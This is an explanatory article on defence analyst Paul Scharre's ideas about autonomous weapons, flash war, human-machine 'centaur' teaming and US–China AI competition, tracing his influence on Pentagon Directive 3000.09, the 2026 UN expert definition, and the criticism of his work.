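# Paul Scharre's Influence on Military AI Policy and the Criticism of His Work

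## Who Paul Scharre is and the four ideas he is known for

Paul Scharre is an American defence analyst and former soldier who writes about the military use of artificial intelligence. He is executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, and the author of *Army of None* (2018), about autonomous weapons, and *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), about AI and national power. Roughly speaking, an autonomous weapon finds and attacks its own targets once someone has switched it on. Scharre led the group that drafted the United States' policy on such weapons, which made it one of the few countries with a written policy when states began to discuss them at the United Nations in 2014.

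Scharre led an infantry reconnaissance team in the Army's 3rd Ranger Battalion and served several tours in Iraq and Afghanistan. From 2008 to 2013 he worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. According to *Paul Scharre*, his official CNAS biography, he led the working group there that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which the department issued in November 2012 and revised in 2023. He then moved to CNAS, where he developed most of the ideas he is known for: a way of classifying autonomous systems, the danger of "flash war", the "centaur" team of human and machine, and the four "battlegrounds" on which he thinks countries compete in AI.

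### Sorting autonomous systems

Engineers and officials used to rank machines by "levels of autonomy", but authors rarely defined the levels the same way. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, abandoned them. Scharre (2015) argued in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* that no single ranking could work because people use "autonomy" to mean three unrelated things.

"Autonomy" can refer to the human's role. A human is in the loop if the machine does something and then waits for approval, on the loop if it carries on by itself while someone watches and can stop it, and out of the loop if nobody can step in. People also use the word for the machine's complexity, which ranges from tripwires and toasters, through rule-based systems such as self-driving cars, to machines that learn and whose behaviour nobody could predict by reading the code. A third sense concerns the task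 the machine does. A land mine and a toaster both work by a simple switch and run with no human able to intervene, but they do different jobs.

These dimensions vary independently, so Scharre considers "full autonomy" meaningless until someone names the task. For example, a missile can become much better at recognising tanks without taking over any decision from a person.

For weapons, the task that matters most is choosing and attacking a target, and Directive 3000.09 turns on it. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, set out the directive's three classes (Michael Horowitz is a political scientist):

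- A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator.
- A human-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one whose operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

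Homing missiles make autonomous weapons hard to define. Some fire-and-forget missiles find their target only after launch and cannot be recalled, so some writers concluded that the missile selects the target. Scharre and Horowitz replied that, by this reasoning, autonomous weapons have existed since the homing torpedoes of the Second World War and there is nothing new to debate. They therefore define a weapon as autonomous if it attacks targets "where a human has not decided those specific targets are to be engaged".

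The C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar) is a gun system that protects American bases. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) describes how its radars track incoming rounds and its software marks off a no-fire zone around friendly aircraft. An operator then checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and presses a button to authorise the shot. The tracking and aiming are automated, but a human is in the loop for each target, so the system counts as semi-autonomous. At least 30 countries own similar defences with a mode in which the weapon fires unless someone stops it. In that mode, the human is on the loop and the weapon counts as supervised autonomous. Scharre and Horowitz had placed counter-rocket systems as a group in that category in 2015.

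The Harpy is an Israeli weapon that operates with the human out of the loop. It flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives into any enemy radar that fits its criteria. The person who launches it does not know which radar it will hit. People often call it a drone, but Scharre and Horowitz regard it as a loitering cruise missile. Its seeker need not be more sophisticated than a homing missile's, and the two weapons differ mainly in how long they can fly. With a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, the Harpy can stay up for at least 2.7 hours. The American HARM, a homing missile that also attacks radars, flies for about four and a half minutes, so it is useless unless the crew already knows where the radar is. This difference makes the Harpy autonomous and the HARM semi-autonomous, even if their electronics are equally simple.

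This classification handles the hard cases better than a scale of machine intelligence would. But a weapon's class depends on how its crew intends to use it and which mode they have switched on. An outsider can't determine either by inspecting the hardware, which makes a treaty harder to verify.

### Flash war

Scharre's best-known warning draws on the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes. American regulators traced the start of the crash to an automated order that completed a sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell faster than any person can follow, reacted to the order and drove the price down. Others have since disputed that account. In April 2015 US prosecutors charged a London-based trader with using such programs to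 manipulate the market, and independent researchers pointed to a combination of causes. Scharre relies on a narrower finding that he sees across the analyses, that automated trading at least made the fall worse.

A flash war would be the military equivalent, in which fighting escalates through the interaction of automated systems faster than humans can stop it. The phrase was in print by April 2015, when the defence news site Defense One (2015) ran a piece about autonomous systems that malfunction together and spiral out of control. Scharre has since explained the mechanism many times, most fully in the 2016 report and in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that runs a podcast on global risks.

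The pressure to automate starts when one side gains an advantage from machines that react faster. Its rivals then automate too, even if they would rather not. Scharre likes to cite Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who asked what the United States should do if a competitor's machines make worse decisions but make them sooner.

Secrecy is another problem. Trading firms don't show each other their algorithms and armies won't either, so each side can test its systems only against a guess about the other's. Openness would also be risky, because an enemy who can predict how a system behaves can manipulate it, which Scharre calls behavioural hacking.

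Eventually the two sides' systems meet, perhaps in a standoff at sea that neither government wants to turn into a war, and interact in a way that neither side's engineers foresaw. For example, an autonomous boat gets too close to another, or an automated defence shoots something down, and the other side's systems respond.

Scharre measures the danger of an automated system by the damage it could do before a human corrects it, which depends on how hazardous the task is and how long the correction takes. When machines exchange attacks within seconds, even a quick supervisor can't keep up. He compares the supervisor to an inattentive driver in a self-driving car on a highway, who has a steering wheel but is really a passenger.

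After 2010, regulators dealt with this problem in markets by adding circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. On one day in August 2015, more than 1,000 of them tripped. They work because someone has the authority to stop all the traders at once. No one has that authority over two armies, or as Scharre puts it, there is "no arbiter to call 'time out'". He made the same point for a wider readership in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018). He wants each military to build human circuit breakers into its own systems, so that a weapon stops at a set limit until a person lets it continue. This would limit the harm done by a military's own weapons, but it could not halt the enemy's.

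The flash war argument rests on analogy, and Scharre is fairly open about its limits. He told 80,000 Hours that there aren't really any historical examples of accidental wars, and that he doubts a collision between drones would lead to full-scale war unless leaders were already looking for an excuse. Missiles and aircraft also take time to arrive, whatever software guides them. He expects machines to become too fast for humans to control first in cyberspace, and on physical battlefields only over 30 or 40 years. His idea of flash war is therefore mostly a claim about how a crisis could become harder to manage.

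### Centaur teaming

Scharre calls the choice between people and machines a false one, even if machines are too fast to supervise and people are too slow to compete. He made this case in 2016 in a law-journal article, "Centaur Warfighting", and in a chapter of the same name in his CNAS report. Machines are fast and precise in the conditions their designers foresaw but brittle outside them, while people can notice that a situation makes no sense.

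Scharre's standard example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983 when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov thought a first strike with only five missiles was absurd, and reported a malfunction. He was right, since the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Scharre says an automated system in Petrov's place would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do.

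The model for the team comes from chess. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997 and a year later founded "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play on the same side. The program catches blunders and finds moves the player missed, while the player sets the strategy, steers the program's search towards promising lines and makes the final decision on each move. People called these teams centaurs, after the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth. Scharre stressed on a U.S. Air Force podcast that the centaur is one "with the human on top".

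Applying this idea to weapons requires specifying the human's role. Scharre uses the example of an American air strike in April 1999, during the Kosovo war. An F-15E crew launched a remotely steered weapon at the reported position of a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. Scharre says the officer played three roles. He was the *essential operator*, because the weapon could not have hit anything without him. He was a *moral agent*, because he judged that hitting the target did not justify destroying a church. He was also a *fail-safe*, because he called off the attack when the facts differed from what the planners had told him.

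Scharre is willing to give the first of these jobs to machines, which will often do it better, but he wants people to keep the moral judgment and the power to stop. In his example, the C-RAM, software does the precise work, and the operator's button separates each shot from the next so that one mistake doesn't become many. The button means little, he adds, unless operators have the training and the habit of using their judgment. Without those, he writes, there is a human in the loop in name only. He blames unwarranted trust in automation for the 2003 incidents in which American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

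The bigger difficulty is time, which Scharre raises himself in a footnote. In chess games with only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the human partner adds nothing and may introduce errors. He expected that time limit to lengthen as computers improved, until people added no value at any speed. He compares fast chess to defence against a barrage of missiles, where he already accepts that a human would only supervise. This concession is uncomfortable because the centaur is his answer to the loss of human control, and it works worst at the speeds where a flash war would happen.

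### The four battlegrounds

*Four Battlegrounds* is about countries rather than weapons. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that he began by asking what the United States and China are competing over if they are competing in AI. In the Industrial Revolution, the measures of power became coal, steel and factory output, and later oil. For AI, he names data, computing power, talent and institutions. Algorithms are as necessary as data or chips, but he leaves them out because they are hard to keep secret and spread quickly.

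He considers the United States and China roughly even on data. China's government collects a lot of data on its citizens, but it restricts what companies may do with consumer data, and American platforms such as Facebook and YouTube each have more than 2 billion users worldwide. He thinks the United States has a massive advantage in computing power because of Nvidia's chips and the American technology in the machines that make advanced chips. That technology lets Washington restrict chip sales to China even from factories in Taiwan. He thinks talent could favour the United States as well. China produces more of the top AI scientists than any other country, but many of them leave to study and work in America, if American immigration policy lets them in.

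Scharre has come to think that the contest over institutions, the organisations that have to put the technology to use, matters most. If American laboratories are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, but the American military is five or even ten years behind the frontier in adopting AI, he argues that a one-year lead at the frontier "means nothing". He also draws on military history, where, in his reading, working out how to use a new weapon mattered more than getting it first or having the best version. Drones are a recent example of institutions using similar technology differently. The US Air Force treats drone crews as pilots and puts them in flight suits in a mock cockpit on the ground. The Army, which flies much the same aircraft from the same manufacturer, calls its people operators. It automated take-off and landing sooner and has been more open to letting one person control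 several aircraft. Scharre calls it an even question whether the American or the Chinese system will adopt AI better.

### His overall position

Scharre accepts some autonomy in weapons. He can see a need for it in a high-intensity war, for instance when a swarm of drones has to attack enemy radars after jamming has cut the link to its operators. He thinks a treaty banning all autonomous weapons is unrealistic because no major military power supports one. He prefers narrower rules, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people rather than tanks, ships or radars. He argues that militaries would lose less by giving up weapons that target people, and that these weapons are more dangerous to the innocent, because a soldier can climb out of a tank and run away, but "you can't stop being a person". He would also like nuclear powers to promise that humans will make any decision to use nuclear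 weapons, and rivals to agree on how their autonomous ships and aircraft should behave around each other in peacetime.

Scharre values human judgment for reasons beyond safety. Scharre (2017) asked which decisions in war we would still want people to make if we had all the technology we could imagine. Part of his answer comes from Afghanistan, where he watched a man through a rifle scope and could not tell whether he was a goatherd or a scout radioing the team's position. The man began to sing, which seemed an unlikely way to pass on information, and Scharre held his fire. Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity* reports another case he described, in which a robot that followed the laws of war would have fired at a little girl. He asked how anyone would design a machine to know the difference between what is legal and what is right.

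He also wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI by enforcing its chip controls more strictly and welcoming foreign scientists. He rejects the term "arms race" for this competition because scholars reserve it for two rivals driving each other to abnormal military spending. He cites a Bloomberg estimate that AI takes up about 1 percent of the American defence budget. He sees no conflict between competition and restraint on nuclear weapons, since a country that thinks automated launch is unwise loses nothing by giving it up, whatever its rivals do. The argument is harder to make for autonomous weapons in general, and he expects competition to push humans out of the loop in at least some kinds of fighting.

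## What official documents and published writing show about his influence

The strongest evidence that Scharre shaped a policy is that he helped write it. A citation by name is weaker evidence, because people often cite writers they already agree with. Shared wording is weaker still, because two texts can borrow from a third. A resemblance between his argument and a government's decision proves very little when many other analysts were arguing the same thing. By this standard, the evidence that he influenced government policy is strong only for his work on classifying autonomous weapons.

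### The directive and its 2026 review

Scharre's group drafted Directive 3000.09, and Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it. A directive passes through many offices before it is issued, so not every line is Scharre's. Two of the directive's phrases have been repeated most widely. It defines an autonomous weapon by its ability to "select and engage" targets without further human intervention, and it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

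Both survived the revision of January 2023. The Pentagon shortened "human operator" to "operator" in the definition, but the directive still defines an operator as a person, as the international lawyer Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The larger changes were procedural. The Pentagon set up a working group to advise the senior officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. It also tied the use of AI in weapons to its ethical principles for AI.

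American officials deliberately left "appropriate" without a fixed meaning. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article on the law and national security website Just Security. In a 2018 paper, the government added that the level can differ between functions of the same weapon. Nobody has to steer the weapon or approve each shot, as long as people decide responsibly how, when, where and why to use it. This flexibility probably helps explain why the phrase has remained in use through three changes of president.

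In June 2026 President Trump ordered the military and the intelligence agencies to speed up their use of AI. His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported the order on 8 June, which puts the deadline in early September.

No new directive appears to have been issued by early December, so nobody outside the government can say what, if anything, the review changed. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published in mid-October, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn still treated the existing term, "autonomous weapon systems", as the Pentagon's own. Both are former Pentagon officials, and Horowitz co-wrote with Scharre in 2015. By law, the defense secretary must notify the defense committees in Congress of any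 change to the directive within 30 days and explain why it was made. Congress may act first. Horowitz and Kahn found dozens of pages of detailed rules on autonomous weapons and military AI in the Senate's draft of the annual defense bill.

### The wording in Geneva

In April 2013, five months after Carter issued the directive, Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, used its definition of an autonomous weapon almost unchanged in a report and named the Pentagon among those who endorsed the definition. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries, but a group of government experts did not agree on a description of a lethal autonomous weapon system until 4 September 2026.

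Paragraph 25 of the experts' report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Apart from "identifying", the core of this description matches the American definition of 2012. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) analyses the report in detail.

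That alone doesn't prove the experts took their definition from the directive, because similar definitions were common by 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants a binding treaty, also defines autonomous weapons as ones that select and engage targets without human intervention, and Sari finds the same idea in most definitions.

A more distinctive match is in the weapons that the definition excludes. The Pentagon gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of the "specific target groups" that an operator may select for a semi-autonomous weapon. The UN experts made an exception for a "specific group of targets". According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, their chair explained shortly before they adopted the report that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined the group themselves. The chair's example was "a particular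 formation that the personnel identified". If the personnel have only named a category, and the weapon selects which objects in it to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous.

Scharre and Horowitz drew nearly the same line in 2015, but the chair mentioned neither of them. Any influence more likely came through American diplomats, since they took an active part in the drafting. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-generated transcript of the debate on 31 August, records South Korea's delegate supporting an American proposal to change "a human" to "a human being", the wording the group adopted.

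Several delegations thought the exception went too far. Bangladesh, Colombia and Panama preferred "group of specific targets", as did the Red Cross. Bangladesh's delegate argued that "specific group" could let the weapon pick out individuals within a broader category, whereas "specific targets" would mean that a human had chosen each one. Ireland objected that the operator's original assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates after launch and the further it travels.

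Just Security finds the same gap in the American directive. If a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation its scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, the tanks may have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one, or whether the commander who approved an attack on the formation would be responsible if the drones hit something else.

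The UN text differs importantly from Scharre's classification on whether a weapon's intended use affects its class. In the American scheme, the class depends partly on how the crew means to use the weapon. The Altius, a loitering drone made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive described an operator making the final decision to attack. Just Security therefore describes it as a potentially autonomous weapon operated as a semi-autonomous one. The UN's experts rejected definitions based on a system's design purpose or main function. Their chair told them that what matters is "what a system is capable of doing". On a literal reading, the Altius would count as a lethal autonomous weapon however cautiously its operators used it.

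The reference to capability also widens the range of components that the definition could cover. Earlier drafts required the parts of an autonomous weapon to be "functionally integrated", but the final text requires only that they operate "together". The chair said that the meaning was the same, though EJIL: Talk! questions this. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and whichever weapon is closest may fire. Read literally, the definition could count every component capable of contributing to such an attack as part of an autonomous weapon. Scharre's three classes are easier to apply to a single missile or gun than to such a network.

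### The November 2026 review conference

The experts had agreed on a description but had not decided what to do with it. That decision fell to the treaty's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026 with no mandate to negotiate a new treaty. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported that the member countries will "elaborate" an instrument and that a group of experts will report back in 2028. The decision does not settle whether the instrument will be legally binding.

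*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the drafts through the final night. Early in the week a clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but the conference works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. At about two in the morning the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and an hour and a half later they had been removed. Løvold favours a treaty and blames the United States as well. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), the American delegation had proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. Stanciuc reported two EU diplomats as saying that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

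This outcome fits Scharre's doubts about a complete ban, but it isn't evidence of his influence, because Russia had its own reasons to refuse. The decision also doesn't commit anyone to the narrower ban he prefers.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disagreed publicly about several uses of the model, including its use in fully autonomous weapons. The directive's terms became part of the dispute. Horowitz and Kahn argue in their Council on Foreign Relations article that the rupture resulted partly from a difference in definitions.

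Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used "fully autonomous weapons" to mean weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets. The Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon systems" is broader because it includes weapons that a human supervises and can stop. For example, it covers an air-defence battery that fires automatically while an operator supervises it, which Amodei's term excludes.

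The two sides also used their terms for different purposes. Amodei's term described something Anthropic did not want Claude to do. The Pentagon's definition determines which weapons need extra approval from senior officials, and the directive bans none of them. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, but notes that the Pentagon has never said so directly. A promise to follow the directive would therefore have given Anthropic less than a promise not to build such weapons.

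Neither definition fits a language model well. Software on a weapon usually has one narrow job, such as recognising a vehicle, and Horowitz and Kahn think it is not yet clear what a large language model would add. Militaries already use AI earlier, when staff compile and recommend targets for a commander to approve. These systems are not weapons, so the directive's weapon classes don't cover them, even if their recommendations determine what the weapons attack. Just Security says the Pentagon should address this use in its update, including what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out actions in several steps.

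The dispute is good evidence that the American debate still relies on the directive's categories. It also exposed a limit of those categories, which the Pentagon defined in 2012 by what happens when a weapon selects and attacks its target.

### Who brought the centaur into military planning

Scharre took the centaur idea from chess, and he may not have been the first to bring it into defence policy. Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, was promoting it by 2015 as part of the Pentagon's third offset strategy.

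An offset strategy uses better technology to make up for an enemy's larger forces. The United States relied on nuclear weapons for this in the 1950s, and on precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft from the 1970s. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the search for a third offset in November 2014, and Work became its chief advocate. Work hoped that AI and autonomy would provide the advantage, especially by combining people with machines. He distinguished collaboration, in which a machine helps a person make a decision, from combat teaming, in which people and robots fight side by side.

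In November 2015, the trade publication Breaking Defense described Work's plans under the headline "Centaur Army". Scharre's law-journal article "Centaur Warfighting" came out the following year, so it cannot have been Work's source. The two men could still have influenced each other earlier. Work ran CNAS before he returned to the Pentagon in 2014, and Scharre moved from the Pentagon to CNAS at about that time.

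Scharre's contribution was to work out what the human should do in a single decision to fire, and military scholars associate the idea with him. In a 2023 article in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College, Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke called his vision of centaur warfighting "influential", though they argued that minotaurs were more likely. That opponents cited him by name in a journal officers read is fair evidence that he has a place in professional debate, but it doesn't establish that any commander has organised a unit around the idea.

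### Flash war in other people's writing

Many writers share Scharre's worry about flash war, but it is hard to show that they got it from him. In a 2017 article in the strategic-studies journal *Survival*, Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer compared autonomous weapons with stock-trading algorithms. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and Work vice-chaired, warned of unintended escalation in its 2021 final report. In their 2023 survey *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues warned that automated retaliation could turn an accident into a war.

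They all wrote after Scharre's 2016 report. But the flash crash was famous, and the phrase "flash war" was already in print in 2015, so anyone thinking about fast automated weapons could have made the comparison independently.

The policy that most closely matches Scharre's proposals concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use them. Scharre has long wanted nuclear powers to make this kind of promise. The commission also recommended in 2021 that the United States publicly reaffirm the principle and seek similar commitments from Russia and China. As an official body with Work near the top, the commission has at least as good a claim to the idea as Scharre has.

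### The four battlegrounds and export controls

Others had already published most of the list in *Four Battlegrounds* when the book came out in February 2023. In 2020, Ben Buchanan, a scholar at Georgetown University, described an "AI triad" of algorithms, data and computing power. The commission's 2021 report listed the parts of what it called the AI stack: talent, data, hardware, algorithms, applications and integration. Three of Scharre's four battlegrounds are on that list under the same or nearly the same names. The fourth, institutions, is close to what the commission meant by integration, though Scharre makes it broader and gives it more weight. Scharre also left out algorithms.

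The timing also makes it hard to credit the book with the most important American policy in this area. The Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, four months before the book was published. Buchanan had joined the White House staff by then, so the triad could have influenced the controls more directly than Scharre's book. Scharre has since argued for stricter enforcement, but so have many others in Washington, and no policy is known to have come from the book.

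### Shared credit and a new command

Even where Scharre's influence is clearest, other people share the credit. Carter used his authority to support the directive, and Horowitz helped explain its categories to a wider audience. Horowitz also ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities when the department revised the directive in 2023. He and Kahn now want people to ask how autonomous a weapon is instead of whether it is autonomous, defining the degree by how much discretion the weapon has in selecting and attacking targets.

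The Pentagon's biggest recent decision about autonomous weapons has no visible connection to Scharre. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes into a single headquarters under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026) obtained the timetable that officials issued two months later and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The officials plan to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October 2027. A new command like this needs authorisation from Congress, but the officials wrote that Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass the legislation.

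Scharre might well see the plan as an answer to his complaint that the American military is slow to adopt AI, but Hegseth's own explanation was about cheap technology. He named the project to create the command after the Battle of Agincourt, where English archers with longbows defeated a larger French army in 1415, and he compared the longbow with mass-produced drones. In the mission statement that Vincent quotes, officials emphasise building affordable unmanned systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange". They do not mention human judgment, for which the new command will depend on Directive 3000.09 and any changes the Pentagon makes to it.

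## Critics who say he legitimises autonomous weapons and the race with China

Many people who want a treaty against autonomous weapons see Directive 3000.09 as permission to build them. Some blame Scharre by name, while others attack the directive, or a view he shares, without mentioning him. Reviewers of *Four Battlegrounds* similarly complain that he encourages a dangerous contest with China.

### The "semi-autonomous" exemption

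The physicist Mark Gubrud (2015) called Scharre and Horowitz "prominent advocates for autonomous weapons" and argued that the directive's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons matters more than its rules. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon twice, but a semi-autonomous one needs no such approval. Under the directive's definitions, a semi-autonomous weapon can search for, identify, rank and attack targets as long as a human has "selected" the target, which can happen before the weapon starts searching. The directive doesn't specify whether a person may select a target by location, type or behaviour, and Gubrud worried that the interpretation would become more permissive as the technology improved.

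Gubrud's main example was Lockheed Martin's Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile. In the company's promotional video, the missile steers around unexpected threats, searches for an enemy fleet, picks out one ship among several and plans its final approach, all without contacting a person. Gubrud asked officials at a Pentagon robotics competition in December 2013 whether this made it an autonomous weapon. They didn't answer, but a *New York Times* reporter later confirmed that the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous. The Pentagon did not make clear what the missile would have to do to count as autonomous.

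Scharre and Horowitz still judged weapons by what the human had decided, and objected to calling anything the weapon does a "decision". Their torpedo example was the German Wren, which homed in on the noise of a ship's propellers. They said the whole debate was "a lot of fuss for nothing" if the Wren was autonomous.

Gubrud answered that the concern was about the future. A missile approaching an unknown ship compares its sensor readings with a database and calculates how well they match. Its designers have to choose the score at which it attacks, and they can't require certainty, because then it would never hit anything. In his view, attacking on that basis is a decision, whatever the crew intended. Less advanced missiles raise the same problem. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* gives the example of a pilot who fires a radar-seeking missile at what he believes is an enemy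 radar. Nobody supervises the missile after launch, and the radar may be on the roof of a school.

Gubrud accepts that his definition covers some very old weapons, including the torpedo. He proposes a treaty that would list the existing types it allows, such as supervised defences against incoming missiles, and ban weapons that hunt for a general class of target. Where operators still approve attacks, he would require an encrypted record of each decision so that inspectors could check that a human had made it. Scharre and Horowitz's reply therefore doesn't refute him. It answers his joke that the Terminator might qualify as semi-autonomous, but only if the Pentagon insists that a human must have chosen a particular ship or group of ships. Outsiders can't check whether the anti-ship missile passes that test, because the answer depends on what its crew knows at launch.

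### A policy without prohibitions

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic reviewed the 2023 version of the directive and found it inadequate. They did not name Scharre, who had left the Pentagon a decade earlier, but several of their objections also apply to the version his group drafted. Officials can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive doesn't specify who determines the "appropriate levels" of human judgment. It covers only the Defense Department, so it doesn't bind the CIA, which has also used armed drones. It allows exports and doesn't ban any weapon outright.

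Critics also object to the revision, in which the Pentagon removed several references to "control", including a warning about unauthorised people taking control of a weapon. The Pentagon also changed the definition of an "unintended engagement". The term used to mean force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target, and now means force used "against" them. Human Rights Watch fears that the new definition leaves out cases where a weapon hits its intended target but wrecks civilian infrastructure nearby. A Pentagon official said the change was meant to broaden the definition. The reviewers welcomed a new requirement that designers limit the area in which a weapon operates as well as the time.

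In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review, which supports Gubrud's argument. The Congressional Research Service's explanation was that the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons. But it would also be true that no weapon had required the review if the Pentagon were classing its most advanced weapons as semi-autonomous.

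In the Future of Life Institute podcast *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), Scharre pointed out that the United States is one of the few countries to review autonomous weapons more strictly than other weapons. This is a fair defence of the rule as written, but a weaker one if no weapon has ever needed the review. He also conceded that there were good reasons to think the existing testing procedures might be insufficient.

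Human Rights Watch would replace "appropriate levels of human judgment" with "meaningful human control". An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls "meaningful" "overly vague, far too contentious" and proposes "mindful" instead, but that word seems hardly clearer. Human Rights Watch's other proposal, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on how much control is enough.

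The broader charge is that careful rules make autonomous weapons respectable. If experts treat a supervising human as a sensible compromise, governments may stop asking whether machines should make these attacks at all. Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic criticise that compromise in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who had argued that autonomous weapons might improve on human soldiers. They write that a human "on the loop" is "no panacea" for the moral and legal problems, partly because the people involved in war are flawed. Scharre agrees that supervision often fails, as his comparison with the inattentive driver shows, but he still accepts it for missile defence.

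The charge holds only if the directive led to weapons that would not otherwise exist. Gubrud offers some evidence that it did. In 2005 the Pentagon cancelled a small cruise missile designed to loiter and hunt for targets, amid concerns about its reliability and legality, and he says the 2012 directive then overrode long-standing resistance within the military. However, Russia, China, Israel, Turkey and others have invested in such weapons without needing an American directive. Scharre has also promoted the technology more directly. The Nation (2024) describes him as an early enthusiast for robot swarms. It quotes his 2014 prediction, made before he became known for warning about such weapons, that future forces would "fight as a swarm", with more mass, intelligence and speed.

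### The Slaughterbots exchange

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which palm-sized drones recognise people's faces and kill them with small explosive charges. In the film, unknown attackers use the drones against politicians and student activists. Russell (2022) recalled in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that he had first given dozens of presentations, some at the United Nations, and led a delegation of scientists to the White House. When that wasn't enough, he turned to a film and a petition.

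Scharre responded a month later in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), an extract from the article, he wrote that the film "works great" as propaganda and "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. He listed four assumptions behind it, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) reproduces:

- Governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction.
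- There are no effective defences against them.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". The American government was already working on ways to jam, shoot down and ensnare small drones, and he wrote that "something as simple as chicken wire" would stop the ones in the film. He also doubted that a treaty would help, because anyone can turn a hobby drone into a crude autonomous weapon. He was still confident that governments could keep terrorists from getting thousands of drones built to military standards, which he distinguished from a few home-made ones.

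Russell replied in January 2018 with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark. They mainly argued that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction because a small group can launch as many as it can obtain, without needing a pilot for each. They said the history of arms control contradicts the idea that a ban would be useless. They also called it wishful thinking to believe that an unregulated arms race would make people safer, though Scharre had not argued for one.

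His rejoinder, CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), showed that both sides thought such drones were feasible. In April 2018, a Swiss government drone centre found that a three-gram charge fired at a model head would probably kill. The two sides disagreed mainly about how governments and societies would respond. Scharre cited two recent attacks by armed groups, one using 13 home-made drones against a Russian air base in Syria and the other using three remote-controlled boats against an oil tanker in the Red Sea. He expected such attacks to grow in scale and autonomy, but did not think these groups could cause mass destruction.

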